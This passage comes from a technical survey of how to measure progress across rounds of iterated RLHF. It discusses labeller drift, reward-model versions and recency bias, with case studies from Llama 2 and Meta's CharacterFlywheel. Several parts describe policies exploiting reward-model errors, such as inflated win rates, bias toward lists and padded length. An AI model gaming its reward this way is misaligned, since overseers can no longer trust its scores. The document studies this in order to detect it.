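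More careful judges widen the Elo gaps between policies, just as they widen the gaps between a reward model's scores. If a win rate rises from 73% to 80% because workers make fewer mistakes, the Elo gap grows by about 68 points. The crowdworkers had plenty of room to improve, since Anthropic's researchers agreed with them on only about 63% of comparisons.

Experience with better models may also have affected how workers compared responses. The context-distilled models of different sizes were closer together in Elo than similar models had been in Anthropic's 2021 tests. Bai and colleagues attribute this mainly to a change in how they sampled responses, but they also suggest that the workers were different, or that their expectations had risen after weeks with better policies. People can also miss real differences. In the 2021 tests, workers rated the two largest models about equally, although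 the researchers didn't believe the models were equally capable.

Changing the judges' instructions can abruptly change policy scores. For *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic told its judges to prefer a thoughtful explanation to an evasive refusal when both were harmless. The reward model for the RLHF policies still used labels from earlier workers, who had received no such instruction. The company also switched to workers from a different supplier, Surge AI. The harmlessness gap between the helpful-only policy and the helpful-and-harmless policy was much smaller than in the earlier paper, and the helpful-and-harmless policy's harmlessness score fell in the later stages of training. The researchers suspect that its reward model was making it more evasive, which the new judges marked down. The policies weren't identical to the earlier ones, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of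 the new instructions.

*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) provides the best evidence that judges change over time. It analyses 1.26 million blind votes cast on Chatbot Arena between May 2023 and August 2024, on pairs of models that never changed. Voters could choose either answer, call a tie or say that both were bad. The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17% over the whole period, and for the same pair of models it rose by 1.7 percentage points a month. Individual voters also chose this option more often over time, and people who arrived later were harsher from their first recorded vote. Controlling for the kind and difficulty of prompts hardly altered the trend.

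Comparisons were much more stable. In 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked one answer didn't change over seven months, with a margin of about 2 points either way. That share had dropped by as much as 9 points during 2023, when there were far fewer votes, so comparisons aren't perfectly stable. Still, the results favour win rates over ratings of single responses. At the Arena's rate, five weeks would add only about 2 points to the "both are bad" share, though Anthropic's regular workers might have changed faster because they spent much of their time with policies that were improving.

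Chen and colleagues also show how to correct absolute ratings. For each of 18 models, they used pairs that didn't include that model to estimate the monthly change in harshness, then subtracted it. This reduced the average rise in "both are bad" votes from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. A team that collects ratings every round could make the same correction with a few policies that it never updates.

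Labellers may also change less gradually. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that a person's state while labelling distorts their choices, and that the distortion passes into the reward model. If so, the same people could label differently from one round to the next when labelling conditions change.

### Separating labeller drift from reward-model drift

Both kinds of drift can change a policy's reward, and labeller drift also affects the reward model through new training labels. To separate them, a team needs saved responses that the reward model and the labellers can evaluate again.

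| Test | What stays the same | What a difference indicates |
|---|---|---|
| Current labellers judge pairs from round 1 again | The responses | The labellers have changed |
| Reward-model versions 1 and 5 score those pairs | The responses | The reward model has changed, for whatever reason |
| The team retrains version 1 on its original labels with a new random seed | The responses and labels | Training alone can produce this much change |

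Suppose labellers in round 1 preferred the first response in a set of saved pairs 70% of the time, and version 1 of the reward model predicted 70%. In round 5, version 5 predicts 80% for the same pairs. If current labellers still choose the first response 70% of the time, the reward model has become less accurate. If they now choose it 80% of the time, the reward model has followed a change in the labellers, and version 1's prediction of 70% matches only the round 1 labellers.

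Anthropic could have run a control comparison like the one Stiennon and colleagues used, by having people compare the same two saved policies in week 1 and again in week 5. Comparing the same saved responses both times would be a stricter test, because the prompts would be fixed too.

A frozen automatic judge can help detect labeller drift. *Do Reviewers Still Reward Lexical Complexity?* (2026) used one to detect a similar drift in 124,000 reviews for ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Over time, human reviewers gave less credit for complex vocabulary, while the judge continued to reward it. The judge's scores agreed with human scores about as well as human reviewers agreed with one another, so the overall agreement did not show this difference. Similarly, a reward model frozen in round 1 could reveal that labellers had changed, but its scores would still reflect the standards of round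 1.

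## Llama 2: five successive versions and how they were judged

Meta trained its assistant Llama 2-Chat in five successive versions, called RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. The team collected new preference data every week and kept retraining its reward models on it. *LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes several ways of checking the versions, including comparisons with ChatGPT by three kinds of judge. Llama 2-Chat scored higher than ChatGPT on Meta's own reward models after the third version. The final version had a smaller lead when GPT-4 was the judge, and human judges found the two assistants about equal.

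### Fourteen weekly batches

Meta's labellers wrote a prompt, chose between two responses and rated their choice as significantly better, better, slightly better or negligibly better. The two responses came from different models at varying temperatures, which kept the data diverse. The weekly batches grew from 5,561 comparisons in the first to 249,356 in the fourteenth, because Meta kept adding labellers and the experienced ones worked faster. The total was 1,418,091. The team held out 1,000 examples from each batch to test its reward models.

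Helpfulness and safety sometimes conflict, so the team trained a separate reward model for each. The final helpfulness model agreed with labellers on 63.2% of held-out comparisons, and the final safety model on 64.5%. On pairs where labellers had called the chosen response significantly better, agreement rose to 80.7% and 94.3%. As the policies improved, a larger share of pairs were close in quality, so a reward model's average accuracy could fall from batch to batch, as at Anthropic.

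Until V4, the team trained the policy only by rejection sampling. For each prompt, the best available reward model scored the latest policy's responses, and the team fine-tuned on the highest-scoring one. This selection uses only the order of the scores. After that, the team added PPO on top of rejection sampling.

PPO uses the scores themselves, and Meta's reward combined two scales. The reward was the safety score for prompts tagged as risky and for any response with a safety score below 0.15, and the helpfulness score for everything else. If the policy becomes safer, more of its responses move from the safety scale to the helpfulness scale, and the average reward can change because the scales have different zero points. The team then whitened the combined scores, which removes the average.

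The 0.15 threshold applies after the logistic function, so it corresponds to a raw score of −1.73. The safety model was trained on comparisons and with an extra loss term for distinguishing safe responses from unsafe ones. With this term, 90.4% of unsafe responses got a negative raw score, against 73.0% without it. The term gives zero a meaning, whereas training only on comparisons would leave zero arbitrary and the threshold would mean little. The threshold still needs checking after each retraining. On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the responses it flagged were unsafe, but it flagged only 55% of the unsafe ones.

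Labellers also moved from simple prompts to more complex ones as the project continued. Touvron and colleagues used a reward model to score responses from models trained on successive batches, each on its own batch's prompts. Both the median and the maximum score fell over time, and they concluded that the later prompts were harder. That is plausible, but the reward model's scores also have a different arbitrary zero for each prompt, and Meta was deliberately collecting more multi-turn conversations. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), which describes a later Meta project, reports that the project's reward model gave systematically lower scores to conversations with more turns. Longer conversations may therefore explain some of the fall in Llama 2's scores.

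### The margin in the loss

Meta used the labellers' ratings to change the reward model's loss to

−log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) − m),

where the margin m is larger for clearer preferences. With a margin of 3, a pair whose chosen response scores 3 points higher has a loss of 0.69, the same as a pair with equal scores under the ordinary loss. Training therefore keeps pushing the scores apart. The team tried two sets of margins for the helpfulness model.

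| Rating | Small margin | Large margin | Accuracy without margin | Accuracy with small margin | Accuracy with large margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 1 | 3 | 79.1% | 80.4% | 80.7% |
| Better | 2/3 | 2 | 66.9% | 67.3% | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 1/3 | 1 | 59.8% | 60.4% | 60.5% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 0 | 0 | 54.5% | 55.0% | 54.3% |
| Average | | | 62.5% | 63.0% | 62.9% |

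The margin improves accuracy by about half a point, but it changes the scores much more. Suppose 88% of labellers prefer response A to response B, and every labeller rates their preferred response as significantly better. The score gap that minimizes the loss is 2.0 without a margin, 2.9 with the small margin and 4.8 with the large one. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 4.8 corresponds to 99% of labellers choosing A, when only 88% do.

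The margin also stretches some gaps more than others. If labellers split 73 to 27 on another pair and all rate their choice as slightly better, the large margin raises the best gap only from 1.0 to 1.6. The first gap was twice the second and is now three times the second, so dividing all the scores by one number won't restore the original scale. In Meta's histograms, the scores moved towards two extremes, and more so with the large margin. Touvron and colleagues warned that algorithms such as PPO can be sensitive to such changes in the distribution of scores.

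The margin is another reason the unit can change between rounds. If labellers become stricter about "significantly better" and rate the first pair as "better", the large margin falls from 3 to 2 and the gap from 4.8 to 3.8, even though they still choose the same response just as often.

### Checks that used a model

At each iteration, the team first compared candidate models by their reward under its latest reward models. This was fast and cheap. It later ran human evaluations on major versions only.

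The team also tested whether a reward reflected the quality of a single response, since the loss only compares pairs. Three labellers rated each response in a set on a scale of 1 to 7. The average reward rose with the human rating for both helpfulness and safety. This is evidence that the arbitrary zero for each prompt didn't hide the differences in quality. But a second reward model that doubled every score and added 3 would pass the same test, so the result doesn't show that two versions of the reward model share a scale.

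To guard against overoptimization, the team kept a more general reward model, trained on varied open-source preference data. As in Anthropic's split-half test, a growing gap between the two models' scores would have been a warning sign. Touvron and colleagues saw no such gap, and suggested that the frequent updates might be preventing it. The two models weren't fully independent, however, because Meta's own also learned partly from open-source data. An outside model may also be a weak judge of this kind of response. Open Assistant's public reward model agreed with Meta's labellers on only 53.8% of helpfulness comparisons, and GPT-4 on 58.6%.

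The reward models and GPT-4 then compared Llama 2-Chat with ChatGPT. A win rate doesn't depend on the zero point or unit of the reward scores, but it still reflects the reward model's mistakes, and only Llama 2-Chat had been trained to score well on Meta's reward models. The paper identifies the judge only as "our reward model", so it is unclear whether one version judged all five policies. If each round's reward model judged that round's policy, the judge changed along with the policy. If the newest version judged them all, recency bias may have favoured the latest policies.

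### Comparing versions during annotation

The human check that needed the least extra work used preference data Meta was already collecting. After training a new policy, the team sampled responses from both the new and previous policies in the next round of annotation. As at Anthropic, the team could then use the labellers' votes both to measure progress and to train the next reward model. Touvron and colleagues call this a comparison "for free".

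These votes come from new prompts, and the win rates estimated from them can be very precise. With 5,000 comparisons, the standard error is 0.7 percentage points, and the later batches each contained well over 100,000.

A team would have to choose sampling temperatures carefully. Meta varied the temperature to get diverse responses, so a new policy sampled at a high temperature might lose to an old one sampled at a low temperature for that reason alone. Using one temperature throughout may not solve this, because RLHF changed which temperature worked best. For an RLHF version of Llama 2-Chat, the highest reward among 10 to 100 samples came at temperatures between 1.2 and 1.3. Each week's votes also cover only neighbouring versions on that week's prompts, so comparing distant versions means chaining the votes together, and a small preference for novelty can add up. Touvron and colleagues describe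 the method as a last check against regression, but give no win rates from it.

Red-teaming provided two more measures. On the 7-billion-parameter model, the number of successful attacks per person per hour fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several rounds of testing and retraining. The team also replayed attacks that had worked on an earlier version, and on average the next candidate resisted 90% of them. The second figure probably overstates the improvement. If a policy responds unsafely to a prompt half the time, then when the prompt is replayed on the same policy, the problem will appear fixed half the time.

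### Three verdicts on ChatGPT

The human evaluation was larger than the automatic ones. Three people rated each pair of responses on a seven-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better".

| Judge | Prompts | Ties | Result for Llama 2-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's reward models | 1,586 for safety, 584 for helpfulness | Practically none, since two scores are rarely equal | Above 50% on both after V3 |
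| GPT-4 | The same | Dropped in the paper's summary chart | Above 60% for the latest version |
| People | 1,917 single-turn, 2,256 multi-turn | 31.5% | 36% wins, 32.5% losses for the 70-billion-parameter model |

Most of the gap between Llama 2-Chat's win rates under GPT-4 (at least 60%) and human judges (36%) comes from the ties. If each tie counts as half a win, the human win rate is 51.75%. If ties are left out, as in the GPT-4 chart, it is 36 / 68.5, or 52.6%. If Meta had forced its judges to choose, the win rate could have been anywhere from 36% to 67.5%, depending on which model they picked in the tied cases.

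When ties are excluded from both evaluations, a gap of at least 7 points remains. The judges' preferences are one possible reason, but the prompts also differed. More than half of the human evaluation used multi-turn conversations, and Touvron and colleagues say its prompts included no coding. To isolate the effect of the judge, people and GPT-4 would have to compare the same pairs of responses under the same rule for ties.

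The human result also depends on how Meta ran ChatGPT. Llama 2-Chat's lead, at 51.75%, is small but exceeds the sampling error of about 1.3 points either way. However, Meta had given ChatGPT the system prompt written for Llama 2-Chat, a set of standing instructions to be helpful, safe and honest. When Meta repeated the evaluation without a system prompt for ChatGPT, Llama 2-Chat's wins rose from 36% to 44%, and to nearly 49% on single-turn prompts. A fixed reference therefore needs fixed settings as well as a fixed model, and saving its responses and reusing them in every round keeps both fixed.

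The three raters often disagreed about helpfulness. Meta measured agreement with Gwet's AC2, a statistic that corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. It ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across pairs of models and was near the lower end when the two models had similar win rates, as Llama 2-Chat and ChatGPT did. One would expect raters to disagree more when responses are about equally good, so low agreement doesn't necessarily mean they were careless. For safety, where raters judged single responses against a list of violations, agreement was between 0.70 and 0.95. It was highest for models that seldom broke the rules, because raters gave most of their responses the same verdict.

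### The version that forgot how to rhyme

The team found the clearest regression it reports by reading outputs, not through any of these measures. V3, which was trained only on responses sampled from V2, was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming lines in poems. The team then changed the method so that later versions also trained on the best samples from all earlier ones. Touvron and colleagues say this fixed the problem and considerably improved performance, but they give no figures.

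An average can easily miss a loss like this. Suppose 2% of prompts ask for rhymes, and the win rate on them falls from 60% to 20%. The overall win rate drops by only 0.8 points, while its standard error on 584 prompts is about 2 points. V3 was also when Llama 2-Chat overtook ChatGPT, according to Meta's reward models. A small fixed set of prompts for each skill, scored separately, would be more likely to show what a new version has lost.

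### Meta's later projects

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of a similar process. In each round, Meta collected new preferences and trained the reward model on all the preference data available at the time. It then trained the policy with direct preference optimization instead of PPO, mostly on the latest preferences. Meta dropped the margin term from the reward model's loss because it helped less as the data grew, so Llama 2 and Llama 3 reward models would score on different scales even if they were trained on identical labels.

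After each round, Meta again deployed several models for annotation and showed labellers responses from two of them, which would allow comparisons between rounds without extra labelling. But for training, it discarded pairs that labellers had rated as similar, so a win rate would have to be calculated before this filtering. Suppose 60% of pairs are close and split evenly, and the new policy wins 65% of the rest. Its win rate is 56% across all pairs but 65% after filtering. Meta also made the prompts more complex as the model improved. Its account of the six rounds contains no reward scores or win rates for individual rounds.

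*CharacterFlywheel* is much more informative. It covers 15 versions of a model for social chat on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, developed between January 2024 and April 2025. Nie and colleagues report the accuracy of four successive versions of the reward model on four batches of comparisons. The table gives the results for saved conversations and names each reward model after the last batch in its training data.

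| Reward model | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| October 2024 | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| November 2024 | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| December 2024 | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

Each column uses the same comparisons throughout, so higher numbers further down show a real gain in accuracy, not a change in the test. An old reward model is inaccurate on new data. The September version lost 15 points within a month, and on live conversations it fell from 60.8% to 50.3%, no better than guessing. Retraining restored accuracy without reducing it on older batches. Nie and colleagues partly credit this to keeping their labelling guidelines almost unchanged.

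Noisy test labels can hide such gains. In a separate experiment, three people labelled every pair. Training on the pairs where all three agreed left the reward model's accuracy unchanged at 59.0% when the test used one randomly chosen label per pair. It raised accuracy from 66.8% to 70.9% on test pairs where all three agreed.

Before the public launch, people compared several versions with a fixed reference, OpenAI's GPT-4o. The win rate rose from 37.4% for version 3 to 46.2% for version 7. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, version 7 should beat version 3 about 59% of the time. People and the reward model also compared each version with the previous one. People preferred the newer version 50.2% to 52.5% of the time, which over four steps implies at most a 60% win rate for version 7 over version 3. The reward model preferred it 53.6% to 57.6% of the time, which implies between 64% and 77%.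 The two human measurements are compatible, but the reward model's comparisons exaggerate the progress, even though preference rates don't depend on the zero point or unit of the reward scores.

After the launch, Meta tested each version on randomly chosen users for a week. It measured engagement breadth, or how regularly people used the product, and engagement depth, or how much they used it when they did. Seven of the eight versions improved on the existing model, the exception being version 12. The reward model scored version 12 above its predecessor 70.7% of the time on user conversations, the highest figure of the project, but only 43.7% of the time on internal test conversations. Engagement depth fell by 2.9% and breadth barely changed. Nie and colleagues concluded that the policy had exploited the reward model's errors.

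Meta now keeps the reward model's win rate below 65%, with 60% as the target, largely because of a single failure. This limit makes the win rate less useful as a measure of progress, because a team that selects models to stay near 60% will see about 60% whether the real improvement is large or small. The prompts used to measure these win rates also changed periodically. The user tests have a different weakness, since engagement isn't the same as quality. Models trained to predict a thumbs-up favoured flattery and friendly goodbyes, and Meta did not use them directly as a reward.

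### What other developers disclose

Production teams repeatedly update their preference data, reward models and evaluation prompts, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a 2025 survey, recommends recording the reward-model version and every part of the reward, including thresholds and normalization. It also recommends testing policies with something other than the reward model that trained them. Published descriptions of individual models often omit these details.

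Cohere's *Command A* (2025) describes a loop in which the latest checkpoints generate responses, a reward model scores them, and the team retrains on the results. Cohere also trained its reward models on recent checkpoints. The description of the loop doesn't give the number of repetitions or a score for any of them.

*Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) describes how Apple trained a reward model for RLHF, but not whether Apple retrained it between rounds. It reports that human graders disagreed on about 20–30% of the preference data, which matters for any comparison of policy scores across rounds. Apple also trained the reward model on grades of single responses. Like Meta's safety labels, these grades could help keep the zero point fixed, as long as the graders' standards stay the same.

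*MiniMax-M1* (2025) describes a reward model that can change in the middle of a run. On open-ended tasks, it compares each response with a saved reference answer and gives 1 if the response is better, 0 if it is similar and −1 if it is worse. An average reward of 0.2 means a 60% win rate with ties split, which is easier to interpret than an ordinary reward. But the reward model tended to score long answers higher, and correcting this before training often failed. The developers therefore monitored the policy for needless length and recalibrated the reward model whenever they found it. They don't explain how they compared rewards from before and after a recalibration. If the average dropped from 0.3 to 0.1 at that point, the policy might be no worse, because the drop might only reflect that the reward model no longer rewarded length.

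## Rescoring earlier versions with the newest reward model

A team that keeps its old checkpoints can rescore every policy, old and new, with the newest reward model on the same prompts after each round. The scores then share a zero point and a unit, which scores from different reward models may not. But the comparison is biased toward the newest policy, because the team has just trained that policy to score well on this reward model.

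### A cross-score table

The numbers in this table are invented. Each row is a policy, each column is a reward-model version, and each cell is that version's average score for that policy.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 1.0 | −0.2 | −1.0 |
| Policy 2 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Policy 3 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.6 |

In every column, and so under all three versions of the reward model, policy 2 scores higher than policy 1, and policy 3 scores higher than policy 2. The training log has only the same-round scores on the diagonal (1.0, 0.9 and 1.6), so someone who had only the log might conclude that round 2 achieved nothing and round 3 a great deal.

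The three versions of the reward model give different sizes for the last step, from policy 2 to policy 3. Policy 3 leads by 0.1 under version 1, 0.2 under version 2 and 1.3 under version 3. If the lead were the same on every prompt, the three versions would predict that people prefer policy 3's response 52%, 55% and 79% of the time.

A change of unit can't explain most of policy 3's lead of 1.3 over policy 2 under version 3. Policy 2's lead over policy 1 grew only from 1.1 under version 2 to 1.3 under version 3. If only the unit had changed, policy 3's lead over policy 2 would have grown in the same proportion, from 0.2 to about 0.24.

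Researchers built similar tables for generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator produces images and a discriminator tries to tell them from real ones. *Skill Rating for Generative Models* (2018) ran a tournament between 20 saved checkpoints of generators and discriminators from one training run. According to the survey *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2018), each generator's tournament score is its average win rate over all the discriminators, so the newest discriminator counts no more than the others. The results tracked training progress about as well as a separate image classifier did.

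The same averaging would put policy 3's win rate over policy 2 at 62%. That figure isn't neutral either, since it gives an outdated reward model the same weight as the current one. It also averages over only three judges. *Skill Rating for Generative Models* used 20 to 60 discriminators and warns that in a smaller tournament, adding or dropping one could change the outcome a lot.

### Where the large lead could come from

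Policy 3 is the only policy in the table that trained against version 3, so it may have learned to exploit version 3's errors. Eisenstein and colleagues produced this effect in their RLHF experiments. When they weakened the KL penalty from 0.1 to 0.025 for assistant policies trained against their smallest reward models, the policies scored higher under those models, but their average score under a much larger reward model fell from 1.43 to −0.35.

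Version 3 may also be unreliable on old responses, because much of its training data came from recent policies. But random errors would make policy 3's lead look smaller. Suppose people prefer policy 3's response 79% of the time, and a reward model scores the response people prefer higher only 52% of the time, whichever policy wrote it. The reward model would then score policy 3's response higher just 51% of the time. Version 3 would exaggerate policy 3's lead only if its errors tended to favour new responses over old ones.

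Some training procedures could teach a reward model to make such errors. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* retrains the reward model without human labels by pairing responses from the policy before and after an update and labeling the newer one as better. It then drops the pairs in which the previous reward model scored the older response much higher, on the grounds that their labels are probably wrong. Most of those labels may be wrong, but the filter also removes the clearest evidence that an older response was sometimes better.

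The resulting reward model's average accuracy on RewardBench, a public test set, still rose from 84.7% to 85.8% after one update and 87.0% after two. The first increase came entirely from reasoning, where accuracy rose from 86.4% to 95.8%. Accuracy fell in the other three categories, but two of them had recovered by the second update. RewardBench doesn't compare the old policy's responses with the new one's, so it can't show whether the reward model favours the newer policy.

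The mix of data matters more with human labels, because the best-fitting reward model depends on which policy generated the responses. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) suggests that this dependence should be weaker for a model that reads two responses together and predicts which one people will prefer.

Training on new preferences can also weaken old ones. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) used direct preference optimization to train language models on one kind of preference and then another. When a model trained for helpfulness was then trained for harmlessness, its average margin between helpful and unhelpful responses fell by 69%, from 0.731 to 0.228. In the opposite order, the harmlessness margin fell by 24%. A model trained for verbosity and then coherence lost only 7% of its verbosity margin. These models were policies with an implicit reward, and they switched goals instead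 of going through rounds of the same task. Still, the losses suggest that a reward model could lose old preferences if a team updates it only on new comparisons. Most of the projects described above mixed new comparisons with old ones, and Wolf and colleagues found in simulations that this produced better policies than using only the newest data.

The lead could also come from selection. Suppose a team saves ten checkpoints during round 3 and keeps the one that version 3 scores highest. If all ten are equally good and their scores contain independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.2, the selected checkpoint's score will be about 0.31 too high on average. Policy 2's score was similarly inflated when the team selected it with version 2, but rescoring it with version 3 removes that inflation to the extent that the two versions make different errors. Real checkpoints from one run are similar,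 so their errors are correlated and the inflation is smaller.

*Mutual-Taught* selects its checkpoints this way. It saves one every 50 steps and keeps the one whose responses most often beat the previous policy's on 2,000 fixed prompts. It compares the responses using the same reward model that ranked the responses for training. If the best checkpoint wins less than 60% of the time, training stops. This rule guards against a policy that scores worse under the reward model, but the win rate will tend to overstate the improvement.

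Finally, policy 3's larger lead under version 3 may reflect a real improvement rather than bias. Older versions often can't distinguish good new responses from bad ones, as Nie and colleagues found with Meta's social chat model. If policy 3 really is much better than policy 2, versions 1 and 2 would probably miss most of the difference.

Recency bias is the tendency of the newest reward model to overstate the newest policy's lead over earlier ones. It can arise because the policy exploits the reward model's errors, because the reward model consistently scores old responses too low, or because of selection. The cross-score table alone can't show how much of the lead is real or how much comes from each of these causes.

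### Why a sibling reward model is a weak check

An obvious test is to train another reward model and check whether the lead holds under it. How much this reveals depends on what the two reward models share. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models for each task and size, so they could compare a reward model with others that started from the same pretrained model and with ones that started from a different pretrained model.

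They sampled up to 64 responses to a prompt, selected the one that one reward model scored highest, and scored it with the other reward models. The table gives the average scores for responses selected from 64 summaries or 32 assistant responses.

| Task and reward-model size | Random response | Pick scored by the model that chose it | Pick scored by siblings | Pick scored by models with different pretraining |
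|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 220 million parameters | 0.60 | 1.99 | 1.91 | 1.71 |
| Summaries, 3 billion | 0.67 | 2.88 | 2.63 | 2.35 |
| Assistant, 220 million | 0.66 | 2.27 | 2.14 | 1.91 |
| Assistant, 3 billion | 0.59 | 2.29 | 2.10 | 1.96 |

The chosen output always got its highest average score from the reward model that chose it. For the larger summarization models, its average score was 0.53 lower under reward models with different pretraining and 0.25 lower under siblings. Checking with a sibling would therefore have found less than half of the exaggeration that a more independent reward model revealed. Across both tasks and all three sizes in the study, that share ranged from 27% to 59%.

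The pretrained models shared a design and a source of text, so reward models built on entirely different language models might disagree more. The models were also small by current standards, although the exaggeration persisted as size increased.

Successive reward models in iterated RLHF usually start from the same pretrained model, so they are siblings too. Their training data differs, so they should share fewer errors than the siblings in this experiment, but version 2 is still not an independent check on version 3. Nie and colleagues took a precaution that has the same problem. They trained the policy against a reward model that scores one response at a time, and calculated win rates with both that model and another that reads two responses together. Both reward models started from Llama 3.1 70B and learned from the same preference data.

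Reward models with different pretraining can still share errors. Eisenstein and colleagues trained assistants against five such models and against the average of all five. With the average and with three of the individual models, the share of responses written as lists rose to about 50%. People had shown no preference for lists in the human preference data, where they made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses. Averaging the scores didn't remove the bias toward lists because the reward models shared it. Summaries trained against an average of reward models also doubled in length and copied longer passages from the source.

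Shared labels can also cause shared errors. For most of their evaluation, Eisenstein and colleagues used a larger reward model trained on the same preference data. When they repeated part of it with PaLM 2, a general language model not trained on those preferences, they found more cases in which extra training made the policy worse. A useful second judge therefore needs a different base model and different labels. It also needs training data from recent policies, or it may show a small lead only because, like version 1, it can't tell the new responses apart.

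### Tests that separate the causes

The most direct test is to have people choose between unlabeled responses from policies 2 and 3 to the same prompts, shown in random order. The team then averages version 3's predicted probability of a policy 3 win across the same pairs and compares the result with how often people chose policy 3. Suppose version 3 predicts a 79% win rate for policy 3, and people prefer it in 65% of 300 comparisons. The standard error is under 3 points, so version 3 has clearly overstated the lead.

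Having people compare policies 1 and 2 as well shows whether the problem is specific to policy 3. Version 3 gives policy 2 a lead of 1.3 over policy 1, the same as policy 3's lead over policy 2. If people also choose policy 2 only 65% of the time, version 3 exaggerates differences in general. If they choose it 79% of the time, the exaggeration is confined to policy 3, and exploited errors or selection are the more likely causes.

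| Cause of the large lead | People compare policies 2 and 3 | An independent, equally up-to-date reward model scores both | Version 3 on held-out comparisons from earlier rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 3 exploits version 3's errors | Win rate well below 79% | Smaller lead | Accuracy holds up |
| Version 3 underrates old responses | Win rate well below 79% | Smaller lead | Accuracy may fall |
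| The team selected policy 3 with version 3 | Win rate below 79% | Smaller lead | Accuracy holds up |
| Version 3 distinguishes good responses better | Win rate near 79% | Similar lead | Accuracy holds up or rises |

The team can separate selection from exploited errors by scoring a checkpoint that it chose in advance, such as the last one in the run. Eisenstein and colleagues always used the last checkpoint of their RLHF runs, which came after a fixed number of steps. If this checkpoint's lead under version 3 is much smaller than the selected one's, and people rate the two about equally, selection explains the difference. Scoring the selected checkpoint on new prompts is easier, but it only removes the luck of a favourable set of prompts and leaves any errors that version 3 makes on all prompts.

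The backward accuracy check in the last column of the table needs no new labels if the team has held out some comparisons from every round, as Meta did for Llama 2. With 1,000 comparisons, an accuracy of 63% has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. The reward models for Meta's social chat model passed this kind of check, since later versions were no less accurate than earlier ones on the oldest batch.

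Version 3 could pass this check and still be biased. If both responses in a pair come from the same old policy, a reward model can order them correctly while scoring both too low. Subtracting 1 point from the score of every response in policy 2's style would leave accuracy on such pairs unchanged but increase policy 3's lead over policy 2 by 1 point. The held-out set should therefore include pairs that mix old and new responses. The old labels also reflect the standards of the people who made them, so a drop in accuracy could mean that the labellers have changed.

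The team can also look for features that version 3 seems to reward. If policy 3 writes lists far more often than policy 2, but people's preferred responses contain no more lists than their rejected ones, exploitation becomes more likely. This isn't proof, because a feature can become more common for other reasons. Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from responses before the reward model scored them, yet the policy's average number of emojis still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They concluded that the policy was imitating earlier turns of the conversation.

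### Evidence from real projects

The accounts of OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Meta's projects described above include no direct measurement of recency bias, which would require people and several reward-model versions to rate the same old and new responses. The closest evidence comes from Meta's social chat model before its launch, when the reward model's scores favored each new version over the previous one more often than people did. This is consistent with recency bias, but Nie and colleagues don't report how people and the reward model rated the same set of responses, or how a later reward model scored the same pairs of versions. The gap could therefore partly reflect different prompts or exaggeration unrelated to recency.

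Touvron and colleagues plotted the distribution of reward scores for successive versions of Llama 2-Chat, which is close to a single column of a cross-score table. The distribution shifted toward higher scores as the worst answers disappeared. They interpreted this as evidence that RLHF had removed bad habits learned from human demonstrations. That may be correct, but the policies were trained to get high scores from Meta's reward models, so we would expect this shift even if quality had improved less.

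A team that keeps its old policies can get some evidence about recency bias without extra labelling by waiting a round and rescoring them with the next reward model. Policy 3 is never trained against version 4, and version 4 is trained on people's judgments of policy 3's responses. Suppose version 4 gives policies 1, 2 and 3 scores of −1.4, −0.1 and 0.5. Policy 2's lead over policy 1 is still 1.3, which suggests that the unit hasn't changed much, but policy 3's lead over policy 2 has shrunk from 1.3 to 0.6. If every new policy's lead shrinks like this a round later, recency bias is a likely explanation. New labelling instructions could also produce the pattern, and rescoring wouldn't reveal an error that both versions share.

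### A progress curve that changes every round

Rescoring also has a practical drawback, because each new version of the reward model changes every point on the progress chart. After round 2, the chart in the first example shows −0.2 and 0.9. After round 3, it shows −1.0, 0.3 and 1.6. The gain from round 1 to round 2 has changed from 1.1 to 1.3, although neither policy has changed. Someone who adds the new 1.6 to the old chart will see a gain of 0.7 over policy 2's 0.9. Scoring both policies with the same version gives a gain of 0.2 under version 2 or 1.3 under version 3.

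Fixed score targets stop working for the same reason. Suppose the team had decided after round 2 to release the first policy that scored 1.0. Policy 2 would have seemed almost ready at 0.9, but a round later it scores 0.3 under the retrained reward model. Every chart therefore needs the reward-model version in its title, and the team should save the old columns instead of overwriting them.

If the team saves each policy's responses, rescoring takes fairly little compute because only the reward model has to run. A project with 15 rounds needs 120 policy scores if each reward model version scores every policy that exists at the time. Filling in the whole table takes 225, because the old versions also have to score the later policies. With 2,000 prompts, the whole table requires 450,000 reward model evaluations and no human labeling. If the team changes the prompts, it needs the old policy checkpoints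 to generate new responses. At two bytes per parameter, each 70-billion-parameter checkpoint takes up about 140 gigabytes.

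## Simulations in which the true reward is known

A cross-score table can show that two versions of a reward model score a policy differently, but not which version is right. Human judges could decide, but few teams can pay them to judge every checkpoint in every round. Researchers who study overoptimization therefore often replace the labellers with a gold reward model, a fixed model whose score counts as true quality by definition. In each round, the gold model labels the comparisons, and the experimenters train smaller reward models on those labels, then train policies against the smaller models. Because the gold model never changes, it can score the policies of rounds 1 and 4 on the same scale and show whether a rise in the reward logged during training reflected a real improvement.

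### The 2022 design

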